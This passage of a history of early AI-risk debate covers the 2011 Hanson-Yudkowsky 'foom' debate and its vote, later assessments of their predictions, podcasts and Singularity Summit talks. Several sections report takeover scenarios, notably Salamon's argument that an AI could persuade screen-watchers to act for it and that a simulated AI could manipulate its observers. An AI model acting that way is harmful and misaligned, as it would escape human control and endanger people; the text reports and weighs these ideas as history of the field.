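Hanson also described a case in which he would share Yudkowsky's worry. He thought human-level machine intelligence would most likely come from whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. An emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all, but a working one is as capable as the person and easy to copy. If computing was already cheap when a team solved the last problem, that team could suddenly have a huge workforce. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive then. But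 he had accepted that a sharp threshold can give one team a large lead, as Yudkowsky expected to happen with a hand-built AI.

Near the end, Hanson returned to the example of New York and said that no one place in it explains what makes it a good city. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

### What the live debate left out

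At Jane Street, Hanson compared Yudkowsky's scenario to a James Bond villain's island and to Captain Nemo, who built an advanced submarine with a handful of helpers. Neither UberTool nor Engelbart came up. Hanson's comparisons are funnier than the Engelbart example but make a weaker argument, because Engelbart tried something like Hanson's imaginary UberTool plan and failed, whereas Nemo's success is fictional. Yudkowsky could answer with a real example, that humans had outcompeted every other species.

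He mentioned optimization power himself but never defined it. Neither man gave his probability of foom, although their audience worked at a trading firm and was presumably comfortable with probabilities.

The most important omission was whether foom would be bad for humans. In his closing statement at Jane Street, Yudkowsky listed this among the questions "we did not get into at all". The audience had heard a good deal about who might end up with the power but very little about why they should be afraid. In 2008 Yudkowsky had objected when Hanson seemed to use "unfriendly" for any competitor that came to dominate the rest. He wrote that a machine far more powerful than everyone else could still be perfectly kind if it had the right goals.

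*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* contains much of what Yudkowsky said. The listener who later typed it out thought his remarks made "a really good concise statement of his position".

### The vote

The audience voted on paper before and after the debate. Votes for the motion fell from 45 to 32 and votes against it fell from 40 to 33, so Hanson won.

These look like numbers of ballots, because the moderator announced them after a count, said that one side had lost seven and the other thirteen, and never mentioned percentages. Each pair adds up to less than 100, so they could in principle be percentages with the undecided left out.

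Hanson therefore won because he lost fewer votes than Yudkowsky. His share of those who took a side rose from 47 to 51 per cent. The moderator assumed the twenty missing voters had become undecided. This pleased Hanson, who told the audience, "You should be undecided." Some of them may have left early or not handed in a second ballot. If twenty of the original 85 voters had dropped out at random, Yudkowsky would have lost thirteen or more votes about one time in six, so the result could easily be luck.

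The moderator rightly called the count "highly unscientific". The totals also don't show how individuals voted. Perhaps nobody switched from Yudkowsky to Hanson, or a dozen people did and nearly as many switched the other way. The moderator collected the second ballots before the last few questions and the closing statements, so those can't have affected the result. Because the motion was milder than foom, we can't tell how many of the 45 believed a machine would take over the world in weeks.

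Hanson played down his victory, writing that it was his second of this kind and that contrarians usually win such debates. The earlier one was against Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, on 14 April 2009, over whether economists should care more about liberty or efficiency. GMU Econ Society's *Caplan Vs. Hanson Debate* (2009) advertised it as open to the public. In *Caplan-Hanson Debate Tuesday*, Hanson admitted that the two didn't disagree much but liked debating and couldn't find anyone else. Caplan led by 42 votes to 10 before the debate and by only 25 to 20 afterwards.

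Hanson's share rose from 19 to 44 per cent in the Caplan debate, a much bigger change than at Jane Street. He gained ten votes, though he still finished behind. His explanation fits this debate well, since a speaker who starts with ten supporters has few to lose and many to win. He was also clearly the contrarian there. *The Caplan-Hanson Debate* reproduces the opening statement in which Caplan accused him of holding an endless list of bizarre views. At Jane Street the audience began almost evenly divided, and Yudkowsky's view was probably the stranger one to most outsiders.

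Contrarians don't always gain, either. Caplan later defended a radical position on immigration at Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates. He reported in *Debate Results* that his side lost 4 percentage points and its opponents gained 28. He thought many people had first voted for his side because they liked immigration, then changed their minds when they realised how far the proposal went.

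### Hanson's second thoughts

Hanson restated his position more clearly on his blog a few days after the Jane Street debate. He wrote that the key question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. For foom to happen, he argued, a team's AI must find an insight that makes it better at thinking in general, then use it to find more such insights faster than all the other teams combined.

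Hanson refused to count fast computer chips, or the ability to edit one's own code, as this kind of advantage, because every AI team would have them. This excludes much of what Yudkowsky had said at Jane Street. But the exclusion is fair only if several teams have a working AI at about the same time, because fast chips are of little help to a team that doesn't yet know what to run on them.

Hanson also answered some of Yudkowsky's other evidence. Yudkowsky had mentioned a simple logic puzzle with cards that most people get wrong, one example of the many mistakes people make in reasoning. Hanson replied that a brain has to sacrifice some accuracy to save time and resources, so such mistakes needn't mean that a much better design is possible. Yudkowsky had also described science as a single trick that let people make discoveries in every field. Hanson thought science had required a large enough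 community but no change to the brain. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

In 2013 Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's complaint that people arguing about AI each pick a favourite analogy and refuse to give it up. He denied doing this. He wanted people to rely on concepts that a community of researchers had already found useful, which for foom meant the economics of growth. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new, but argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone in the last few million years and growth had made a sudden, lasting jump only three times.

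This is a sensible rule when there is no better evidence. But economists have no data on workers who can redesign their own minds, so their models may leave out the very thing in dispute.

### Caplan's objection to both

In a post on Econlib (2013), Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He wrote that clever adults don't become steadily cleverer, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off.

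Some of his readers said that people do make themselves more capable, with pencil and paper, computers and better ways of studying. Others said that people don't, because they can't get at the workings of their brains, whereas a program with access to its own code could. The second answer is better because it explains why Caplan's evidence about people might not apply to machines. One reader also pointed out that self-improvement could level off far above human ability.

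Caplan's own summary was "I'll believe it when I see it." One reader asked whether he would have taken the same attitude to the first atomic bomb.

### Whose predictions fared better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, is the most detailed comparison. It reviews the predictions in the book that later events had tested and gives Hanson a slight edge.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Modern language models don't need it and easily surpass it. He also expected hand-built AI to arrive before brain emulations, while Hanson leaned slightly the other way. Emulations still look as distant as they did in 2008.

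Hanson's view of computing power held up better. Yudkowsky had guessed that the right program could run a roughly human-level mind on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But the great advances after 2012 came from running neural networks on far more hardware, much as Hanson had suggested in his remark about old methods. Hanson had also predicted that AI projects would settle on similar designs, so that an improvement to one would help the others. Nearly all of them came to use neural networks, and most of the leading ones used a single type, the transformer.

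Some commenters disputed this last point, objecting that companies can't simply transfer knowledge from one language model to another and mostly train each new system from scratch. That seems right about what the systems have learned, but research ideas have spread widely between companies, and Hanson's doubt that one team would get far ahead depended only on that. Another commenter divided the credit differently, saying Yudkowsky was right about the early arrival of AI and the success of very general designs, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

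Yudkowsky thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He was impressed by how many different things GPT-3 could do with a fairly simple design. The essay's author looked in the book for a clear prediction of this and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 became better than any human at the board game Go without studying any human games or needing the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries.

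Language models are more relevant because they are much less specialised, and they support both men's views. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so Hanson was right that content would matter. But Yudkowsky had said at Jane Street that an AI could skip college and download what people knew from the internet, which is fairly close to what happened. Hanson treated the need for human knowledge as an obstacle to a newcomer, but that knowledge turned out to be easy for a machine that can read to copy.

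Hanson's sense of timing has held up badly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones. Later, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the next great jump in economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He may yet be right about the economy, but the AI boom has gone much further than the ones he compared it to.

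Foom is no longer an eccentric subject. Der Spiegel (2026) traced the word back to 2008 in an article on self-improving AI, and quoted the AI company Anthropic's warning that such systems, though not yet achieved, "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubted that an explosion was imminent, but Noah Smith, on whose blog the piece appeared, wrote in his introduction that belief in a fast takeoff was widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Two months later Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about an intelligence explosion.

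The popular belief may be wrong, and it isn't quite the one Yudkowsky defended in 2011. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of AI's development from the speed and scale of the change. The Jane Street motion was about a different question, how large a share the leaders would get. So far the leaders have been big companies with expensive computers, many customers and rivals close behind, which looks more like what Hanson expected than like an AI built in a basement. But no AI has yet improved itself in the way Yudkowsky meant, so the motion is still undecided.

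Near the end of the Jane Street debate, a man asked how long it would take to go from a machine a tenth as capable as a person to one ten times as capable. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a shorter time would make it more likely that one group would get far ahead, provided everything else continued at the same speed. Hanson set that condition, which matters because a leader gains nothing on rivals who speed up by as much.

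## Interview podcasts, 2009 to 2013

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated for ninety minutes at Jane Street about who would get ahead in an intelligence explosion, but never reached the question of whether everyone else should fear it. Podcast interviewers were more likely to ask that question. They weren't trying to win, so a guest could explain the danger from the beginning and tell listeners what to do about it. He could also skip the weakest parts of his argument if the host didn't recognize them.

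The hosts had quite different audiences. Stephen Euin Cobb and Nikola Danaylov made programmes about the future, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed philosophers about God, and Russ Roberts mostly interviewed economists.

### Half an hour with Yudkowsky

Cobb's podcast, The Future And You, was for people who already enjoyed futurism. In *October 28, 2009 Episode*, Cobb (2009) introduced Yudkowsky as an AI researcher and listed his publications, including two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Two months earlier, commenters on Aaronson's blog had questioned whether Yudkowsky was qualified to speak at all.

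The episode notes list three topics about AI and five about human rationality, such as what percentage of people count as rational and how listeners could improve. In a thirty-minute programme, each topic would average less than four minutes.

The AI topics included why it might be "monumentally dangerous" to create AI with evolutionary software. In a genetic algorithm, for example, the programmer chooses the test the variations must pass but doesn't write the winning program and may not understand how it works.

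In his writing, Yudkowsky usually illustrated the problem with human evolution. Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, but it produced people who want friendship and music, and who use contraception. An AI bred in this way might likewise pass every test while wanting something the tests didn't measure.

This warning is still relevant, although developers now mainly use a different method. They adjust a neural network in small steps until its behaviour scores well, and they don't write its goals by hand either. Yudkowsky later made a similar point to Aaronson, saying that engineers grow such systems more than they build them.

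Cobb also asked Yudkowsky to estimate the chance of successfully making a Friendly AI. The notes mention his estimate but don't include the figure. It was a good question because listeners could learn from the answer how worried he was. In the Jane Street debate, neither debater had given a probability for foom.

The notes contain no sign that Cobb challenged Yudkowsky about the timescale, though Aaronson had told him that August that AI might take thousands of years. They also contain no mention of Hanson's objections to foom, which were nearly a year old by then. A listener new to the subject could have finished the episode without learning that well-informed people disagreed with Yudkowsky on both points.

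### Believers and critics on Singularity 1on1

In Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, Danaylov recalled reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* back to back and feeling that he had to dedicate his life to the subject.

He nevertheless interviewed people who thought it was nonsense. His website, Singularity Weblog, lists episodes with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis ("Are We Building Gods or Terminators?") and with Michael Shermer, a prominent sceptic. The episode with the linguist Noam Chomsky is titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!"

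Horgan appeared in October 2010, right after Jason Silva, an enthusiast who believed humanity would eventually conquer death. Danaylov called Horgan perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil and the Singularity, and said he had invited him to present the opposite view. Danaylov, who used the nickname Socrates, said he asked the questions, his guests answered, and listeners made up their own minds. He admitted to having an opinion but advised listeners not to give it much weight.

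Horgan, who had questioned Yudkowsky in 2008, was the interviewee this time. The episode took its title from his book *The End of Science*, in which he argued that scientists had already made their greatest discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, and would mostly fill in details from then on. In the subtitle of his next book, he wrote that the human brain "defies replication, medication, and explanation".

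If Horgan was right about the brain, uploading was hopeless. But the end of great discoveries wouldn't rule out AI, because engineers can build remarkable machines without finding new laws of nature, as they did in going from the first computers to smartphones.

Muehlhauser appeared on the show in January 2012, soon after he became Executive Director of the Singularity Institute. Danaylov (2012), in *Luke Muehlhauser*, called him one of the show's "best and clearest spoken" guests so far. They talked for 56 minutes about Muehlhauser's childhood as a pastor's son in northern Minnesota, his loss of faith, the Institute's work and humanity's chances of surviving the Singularity.

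Danaylov did raise criticisms, asking about Muehlhauser's lack of a university degree and the charge that the Singularity was a "religion for geeks". Both questions were fair, and Muehlhauser, who had left evangelical Christianity, was unusually well placed to answer the second. But they were about the people who believe in the Singularity, and a guest could answer them fully without giving any reason to think that an AI could rapidly improve itself.

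Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview began, "Superhuman AI is coming this century. By default, it will be disastrous for humanity." Muehlhauser then asked listeners to donate and researchers to help with problems in mathematics, decision theory and cognitive science.

In three or four sentences, Muehlhauser gives a forecast, a warning and something to do, which is more than the Jane Street audience heard in an hour and a half. His forecast is much more confident than the Institute's 2010 paper, which deliberately gave no date, and Aaronson would surely have asked him to justify it. The forecast and the paper don't quite contradict each other, because a century is a long time.

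### Muehlhauser's path from atheism to AI

Muehlhauser started his own podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, in January 2009 to go with his blog, Common Sense Atheism. He described the podcast as an "interfaith interview show" about the divide between Christianity and atheism. In the first episode he interviewed Robert Russell, the founder of a centre for theology and the natural sciences, and also told listeners how he had lost his faith. In the second he spent two and a half hours discussing whether Jesus rose from the dead with Mike Licona, a defender of Christianity.

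None of the show's first thirteen episodes, which ran through 11 January 2010, was about AI. Muehlhauser first came across the idea of an intelligence explosion around the middle of that year, so any guests he invited to discuss it must have appeared later.

The show's admirers valued it for subjects other than AI. In February 2010, Exapologist's *lukeprogs excellent podcast* (2010) recommended it for its philosophers of religion, including Graham Oppy and Wes Morriston. Skeptic Ink's *complimentary earplugs part 9 of 100* (2012) looked back on all ninety episodes after the show had ended and highlighted those with Bob Price, Richard Carrier and Zachary Moore. It presented the series as a philosophical approach to "the problems created by faith-based thinking" and did not mention AI.

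Muehlhauser described his change of career in "My Own Story", a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Leaving Christianity had shown him that he could be certain of things he had no evidence for, and he wanted to know how that was possible. This led him to Less Wrong, where he read I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it "ran me over like a train", because it seemed to follow from things he already believed.

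He spent a week looking for counterarguments and decided that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept progressing. He then put his other projects aside and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written.

Muehlhauser's interest in moral philosophy had prepared him for the other half of the argument, the claim about goals. He hadn't yet read Yudkowsky on how complicated human values are, but he had read the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason can tell you how to get what you want but not what to want. If Hume is right, a machine could be very intelligent and still not care about people. Muehlhauser had discussed related questions on his podcast in October 2009 with Don Loeb, whom he interviewed about moral irrealism, roughly the view that there are no objective moral facts, but he credited Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene rather than his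 guests.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that he hadn't thought he was special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship. Louie Helm, a volunteer who later joined the staff, had to talk him into it over Skype. Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011, and the Institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer. He was running the organisation within nine months of first contacting it.

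In March 2011, as an outsider, he urged the Institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly because it would look more credible. But after he moved, he decided that this was usually a waste of time. He said that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than the journals, and that publication took four months to two years.

That makes sense if the aim is to solve problems quickly, but it does little for outsiders who can't judge the work themselves and rely on reviewers.

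The podcast probably helped to make Muehlhauser known, but there is no sign that it got him appointed. The Institute had appealed for donations to pay his salary as a researcher, saying that it needed someone who knew the science and could speak to popular audiences. Two years of interviews were good practice for that. However, the work it praised was mostly writing, teaching and organising, and Muehlhauser thought the staff had chosen him largely because they could see that he took rationality seriously and would admit when he was wrong.

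There is better evidence that he brought some of his audience with him. He described Common Sense Atheism readers who had thought the Singularity "pretty kooky" but reconsidered because he took it seriously, and who followed him to Less Wrong. This is his own impression, and he gave no numbers, but it is plausible because these readers had watched him give up a religion when the evidence went against it.

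In December 2011 he appealed directly to his atheist readers. In a message that Triablogue (2011) reproduced, he told them that the slow death of religion was "just a start", because every few decades people invent a technology that could destroy the species, and he asked whether they wanted to be heroes.

Triablogue, a Christian blog, was unimpressed and criticized what it called the "rotting foundation" of Muehlhauser's morality. Three days earlier, in a post about desirism, he had admitted that he probably wouldn't continue another of his podcasts, Morality in the Real World. Desirism was the ethical theory of Alonzo Fyfe, a guest on two of the first five episodes of Pale Blue Dot. The blog had found a real difficulty, since someone who wants to give a machine the right values needs some idea of what they are. But people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree that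 it would be bad for everyone to die.

Muehlhauser wrote that critics would say he had grown up believing he was on a mission to save humanity before a super-powerful being arrived, had lost his faith, and had then found a replacement. He said he did not remember any such sense of mission but admitted that he was drawn to "epic" things, such as the film *Avatar*.

He conceded that facts about his psychology "do provide some Bayesian evidence" about how far to trust him, rather than dismissing the objection as psychology, as Yudkowsky did with Horgan. This is a better answer because it lets listeners discount his enthusiasm and then look at his reasons.

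Some people on Less Wrong wanted more of those reasons. In the discussion *What evidence justified a prior strong enough as to be updated on a single paragraph*, one reader defended Muehlhauser by saying that Good's paragraph had pointed out an inconsistency in his beliefs more than it had provided evidence. But the same reader noticed that Muehlhauser hadn't explained why those beliefs implied an intelligence explosion.

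Good's paragraph has a serious gap because it doesn't show that each improvement would lead to another at least as large. Yudkowsky later described this condition to Horgan using the number *k*.

### An economist's questions

EconTalk, Roberts's weekly podcast, released its interview with Hanson at the beginning of January 2011, about six months before the Jane Street debate. A post on Econlib (2011), the site that hosted the podcast, recommended the interview on 3 January. The episode ran for 97 minutes, and Hanson noted that it was Roberts's longest in more than two years.

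Hanson used "singularity" to mean a sudden, large increase in the rate of economic growth. EconTalk (2011) summarised his claim that world output, which then doubled about every fifteen years, might come to double every two weeks, nearly 400 times as fast. After a year at that rate, the economy would be about 67 million times as large.

Hanson thought the likely route to this was brain emulation, with cheap copies of workers driving the growth. His theory is less frightening than Yudkowsky's in at least one respect, since a copy of a human would start out with human values.

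Roberts told his listeners that it might all sound crazy, but that Hanson made it "actually sound plausible". Hanson described Roberts's two main doubts in *Roberts On Robots*, on Overcoming Bias.

Hanson argued, as Pigliucci's critic had, that a good enough model of the brain's parts and their connections must behave as the brain does. Roberts answered that not everybody accepts that the brain is purely physical. "Being a religious person I'm capable of imagining something that is not observable," he said.

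Lanier and Pigliucci had got stuck at about this point, but it needn't have mattered much here. If the unobservable something has no effect on what people do, an emulation without it will still do their jobs. If it does, scientists should in principle be able to observe brain cells behaving in ways that physics can't explain. Hanson's real difficulty was practical, because a "good enough" emulation might require far more detail than anyone could scan.

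Roberts's other doubt was about wages. Hanson asked him to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour. Hanson said that letting in everyone who wanted to come would push wages down to a dollar, and that cheap robots would do the same for any task they could perform. Roberts objected that new workers also raise the pay of people whose skills complement theirs, and that there would be "complicated secondary effects".

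One of Hanson's readers supported Roberts, arguing that wages didn't seem to fall much when machines replaced human muscle around 1900 or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. The reader also expected voters to demand a share of whatever the robots produced, and thought the public might end up owning the robots, as it owns the beaches in California.

The history is good evidence about machines that do only some human jobs, but much weaker evidence about emulations, which by definition could do anything the original person's brain could, including most of the complementary work. Dourado wrote in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that a worker would then earn no more than it cost to rent a machine for the same task, so anybody who owned no capital would live at subsistence level. He thought Hanson had the basic economics "exactly right", but suspected that human behaviour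 might change the outcome.

Hanson invited other economists to comment, and Karl Smith and Nick Rowe did so within two days. The physicist Steve Hsu found little new for people who had already thought about the subject, but liked the history of growth. In Infoproc's *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), he agreed that emulation was the most plausible route to AI in the near term, because much of the design already existed in nature. He doubted that AI would get very far soon without using the brain as a model. Language models have since advanced a great deal without brain scanning, although their neural networks are loosely based on the brain.

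Two listeners commented on Econlib. One found the talk excellent but wished Hanson had said earlier that the first farmers seem to have been shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and that economic progress can therefore make people poorer. The point was important because Hanson, according to EconTalk's summary, argued for the virtues of a world of emulations. The other listener wasn't sure whether Hanson or Kurzweil had invented the Singularity, and preferred Kurzweil.

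Neither the summary nor Hanson's account mentions a machine whose own goals are bad for people. EconTalk's audience therefore heard a careful discussion of how AI might affect wages, but apparently little or nothing about the danger that worried Yudkowsky. Roberts asked about what an economist would notice. Cobb and Danaylov were more interested in AI risk, but had less of the knowledge needed to challenge the arguments for it.

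### When the host argues back

Less Wrong readers asked some obvious questions that the interviewers did not. When Muehlhauser became Executive Director, he invited questions and answered them on video. One reader asked what he would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Another asked what he would have Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, work on if Tao offered to help for free.

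Muehlhauser answered the question about Tao by listing several problems, such as how a machine that can edit its own code should make decisions, and how to give it preferences about the world and not just about a reward signal. He admitted that the Institute still needed to write these problems up in full technical detail and was short of the people and money to do it. This was relevant to anyone who had heard him ask for researchers on Singularity 1on1.

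A host can get useful answers without agreeing with his guest. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in writing years after their 2008 dialogue. Horgan was no more convinced than before, but he asked short questions and printed the replies, including the explanation of *k* and a list of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong. The improvement wasn't all due to Horgan, since Yudkowsky also had years of practice by then and time to compose his answers.

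Danaylov's first interview with Hanson appeared on 2 February 2013, and in Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson* he admitted that he had struggled to keep up. He invited Hanson back and posted the second conversation on 20 February, with the subtitle "Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!" Writing under his nickname, Socrates (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, he called it "by far the most vigorous debate ever" on the show and said he had rarely disagreed more with a guest.

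## Recorded conference talks and the Less Wrong video Q&A

Danaylov could interrupt Hanson when he disagreed, but most speakers at the Singularity Summit spoke alone on stage. The Singularity Institute recorded their talks and put them online for free.

### From the stage to the web

The Institute charged $50 for conference tickets instead of the usual hundreds of dollars because it wanted a large audience, as Emerson (2007) explained on its behalf in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who spoke there, put attendance at about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007).

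The first recordings were slow to appear. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit* (2007) announced the full video and audio of the 2006 Summit in May 2007. After the 2007 Summit, the Institute posted audio within weeks, and edited video was to follow. The Institute also filmed interviews with speakers, and IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) links to one with the futurist Jamais Cascio, which viewers could play on the page or download as a 65-megabyte file. Modha's *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* (2009) reported in February 2009 that the 2008 talks were online.

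The recordings let people check second-hand accounts of the talks. Luttrell (2007) followed the 2007 Summit through live blogs and was disappointed by "so many apparently superficial opinions". He later added a link to the presentations for his readers.

By December 2010, talks and debates from that year's Summit were free to watch on Vimeo. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) listed eight recordings at first and then twelve. They included talks by Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind around that time, and a debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray about whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically.

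Less Wrong viewers were grateful but had complaints. The camera stayed on Hassabis's face while he explained a graph, so one viewer had to memorise what he said and skip back to a shot of the slide. Another only listened to Yudkowsky's talk because the camera was so unsteady. Several people saw only a still image. Someone eventually posted Hassabis's slides separately.

The Institute used another video site, FORA.tv, for the 2012 Summit, as 33rd Square's *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012) shows. Volunteers had meanwhile begun transcribing the talks, and they divided up the work in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* to avoid transcribing any talk twice.

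AI risk was a small part of the conference talks. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the conferences from 2006 to 2012, lists about 150 talks, panels and conversations. Judging by their titles, fifteen to twenty of these, or roughly one in eight, were mainly about the dangers of AI or how to make it safe. The others covered topics such as longevity, brain scanning, personal genomics and the history of violence. None of the fifteen titles from 2008 is clearly about AI risk, although Horgan came that year to debate Kurzweil.

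Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits and Yudkowsky at five. Anyone who discovered the Institute through these videos could easily have thought it was an organisation that promoted Kurzweil's ideas.

### Arguments from the stage

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky gave a talk on his three schools of thought about the Singularity. According to Reason (2007), he described Good's feedback loop and a mind running a million times faster than a brain. He was still using the example of the fast mind at Jane Street four years later. Reason reported that the schools "vary on details" and quoted his conclusion that they "support each other", but only their modest claims support each other.

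Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, made a fuller case for worrying about AI when she opened the 2009 Summit in New York. In her talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that intelligence can transform the world and that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. She said an uncontrolled explosion would kill us, but a controlled one could save us.

She admitted that nobody knew what kind of AI people would build, and compared talking about non-human minds to talking about foods that aren't pineapples. So she looked for conclusions that would hold for almost any powerful AI. She also told the audience she wasn't relying on Moore's Law.

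Salamon used evolution to argue that machines could far surpass people. Human ancestors slowly became more intelligent until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, they were just intelligent enough to create a culture. Culture then changed much faster than biology, so humans may still be close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but it doesn't establish how far machines could exceed it.

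Salamon argued that an AI would not need a body, because even if it controlled only the pixels on a screen, it could persuade the people watching to act as its arms and legs.

On speed, she argued that the first digital mind might be very hard to make, but the second would only be a copy. If one could run on an ordinary computer, there might soon be billions of them, earning money or doing AI research. Researchers could also test a change to a digital mind in minutes, whereas bringing up a child takes twenty years and often has unexpected results. She conceded that expensive hardware might slow things down. In a summary posted the same day, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Wood (2009) took her to mean that we can't rule out a sudden explosion, which is about as much as her argument supports.

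Salamon then explained why an uncontrolled explosion would be fatal. A powerful AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most ways of rearranging people would kill them. Some people hoped that an AI would keep humans as trading partners, but she doubted that we would be the best partners it could design. To those who hoped it would leave us alone, as we leave ants alone, she answered that people have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. She didn't expect an AI to treasure human culture either, because other minds needn't share our tastes any more than dung beetles do.

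Salamon's argument is weakest where it moves from the goals an AI could have to the goals it would have. Programmers don't pick goals at random, so even if most possible goals would be fatal to us, the ones they choose might not be. She needed a further argument that ordinary care isn't enough. The Institute's paper the following year supplied one by stressing how hard it is to write down what people value.

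Her remedy was to design a single mind whose behaviour people could predict. An engineer can build a bridge that stays up without knowing how every possible bridge would behave. She also considered the fear that such an AI would freeze humanity in a pleasant but unchanging state. She said an AI that served your goals wouldn't create that future if you would regret it.

Salamon could cover all this in a short talk because nobody interrupted her to dispute whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but her reasoning also went untested. She ended by inviting people to find her at the break. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, thought she had rushed the final part, on what to do. A reporter for Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) came away from the opening talks with "plenty of reasons to worry" and noted that no speaker had disputed that machines would become more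 intelligent than people.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose later lecture on the Singularity annoyed Pigliucci, spoke on the same day. Popular Science reported that he rejected brain emulation as the route to superintelligence and wanted to evolve AI from programs in a simulation. A simulation offers some protection because the programs can't act directly on anything outside it. But researchers would have to watch the programs to learn from them, and Salamon had just described what a clever AI might do to people watching a screen. Yudkowsky, whom Cobb interviewed at the same conference, thought evolving AI might be extremely dangerous.

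This was a real disagreement about safety, but viewers had to compare separate recordings to notice it. The New Atlantis counted Chalmers's video among the best of the year. Its blogger had complained on the first day that the talks were too short to give more than an overview, and that many speakers still included more detail than anyone could absorb.

### A panel on public television

Later that month, Yudkowsky joined a discussion on a subject chosen by others on The Agenda with Steve Paikin, the main current affairs programme of TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster. The programme aired live for five nights from the atrium of the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Waterloo, during a science festival. TVO's *Chris Hadfield, Mike Lazaridis and top scientists part of stellar lineup* announced programmes on space travel, constant connectivity, genetic privacy, robots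 and trust in science, all also available online.

The robotics episode of *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* aired at 8 pm on 22 October 2009 before a studio audience (Belfiore, Lipson and colleagues, 2009). The speakers were the writer Michael Belfiore, the Cornell roboticist Hod Lipson, Yudkowsky, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Paikin. The announced questions were how robots would change people, whether they would speed up human evolution, why anyone would want a more robotised society and whether there was any choice.

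The question about choice came closest to Yudkowsky's concerns, but none of the questions was about whether a machine might pursue goals that were bad for everyone. He also shared the hour with three other guests, but the programme could reach people who would never have looked for a Summit talk. The Perimeter Institute introduced him as an AI theorist who also wrote about rationality, and it still keeps the recording in its online archive of scientific talks. Doctorow said in Craphound's *Video from Quantum 2 Cosmos talks* (2009) that the panel had been "lots of fun".

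The Agenda returned to the subject on 26 February 2015 with "Rise of the Machines?", whose guests included Omohundro and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Omohundro (2015) wrote in *Ontario television discussion of the “Rise of the Machines?* that they discussed the risks and benefits of AI and whether the recent concerns of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others were warranted.

### Questions chosen by vote

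The audience set the questions for the Less Wrong video Q&A. The organiser opened a thread for them on 11 November 2009, and *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the organiser's rules. Readers had to post each question in its own comment so that people could vote on it separately. The thread would stay open for at least a week. The organiser warned that Yudkowsky would ignore any question he didn't want to answer, however many votes it had.

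The thread grew to more than 650 comments. Yudkowsky filmed his answers to thirty of the top questions on 11 December. A volunteer later typed them out in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, which runs to about 16,000 words.

Fewer than half of Yudkowsky's answers in the Q&A are mainly about AI. The first four cover his online reading, the books he recommended, his working day, and his brain, including his IQ. Others deal with anime, loneliness, and his parents' religion.

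One of the best questions came from a reader who had followed the Summit, where Yudkowsky had said on a panel that people ought to do what needs doing, whatever they enjoy or have a talent for. Thiel had then wished that string theorists would work on AI or ageing instead, and nobody present disagreed. The reader asked whether intelligent people really had only two legitimate occupations, working on the Singularity or getting rich on Wall Street and donating the money, and what that implied about Beethoven or science fiction.

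Yudkowsky's answer was essentially yes. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said. He imagined a child in a happy future asking what you did when everything was at stake. You say that you made art to inspire people to fight global warming, and the child asks, "What's global warming?" But he admitted that very few people could live by this standard and that he wasn't one of them. He also thought that a banker earning $500,000 might do more good by living on $100,000 than on $50,000, because more people would follow the example.

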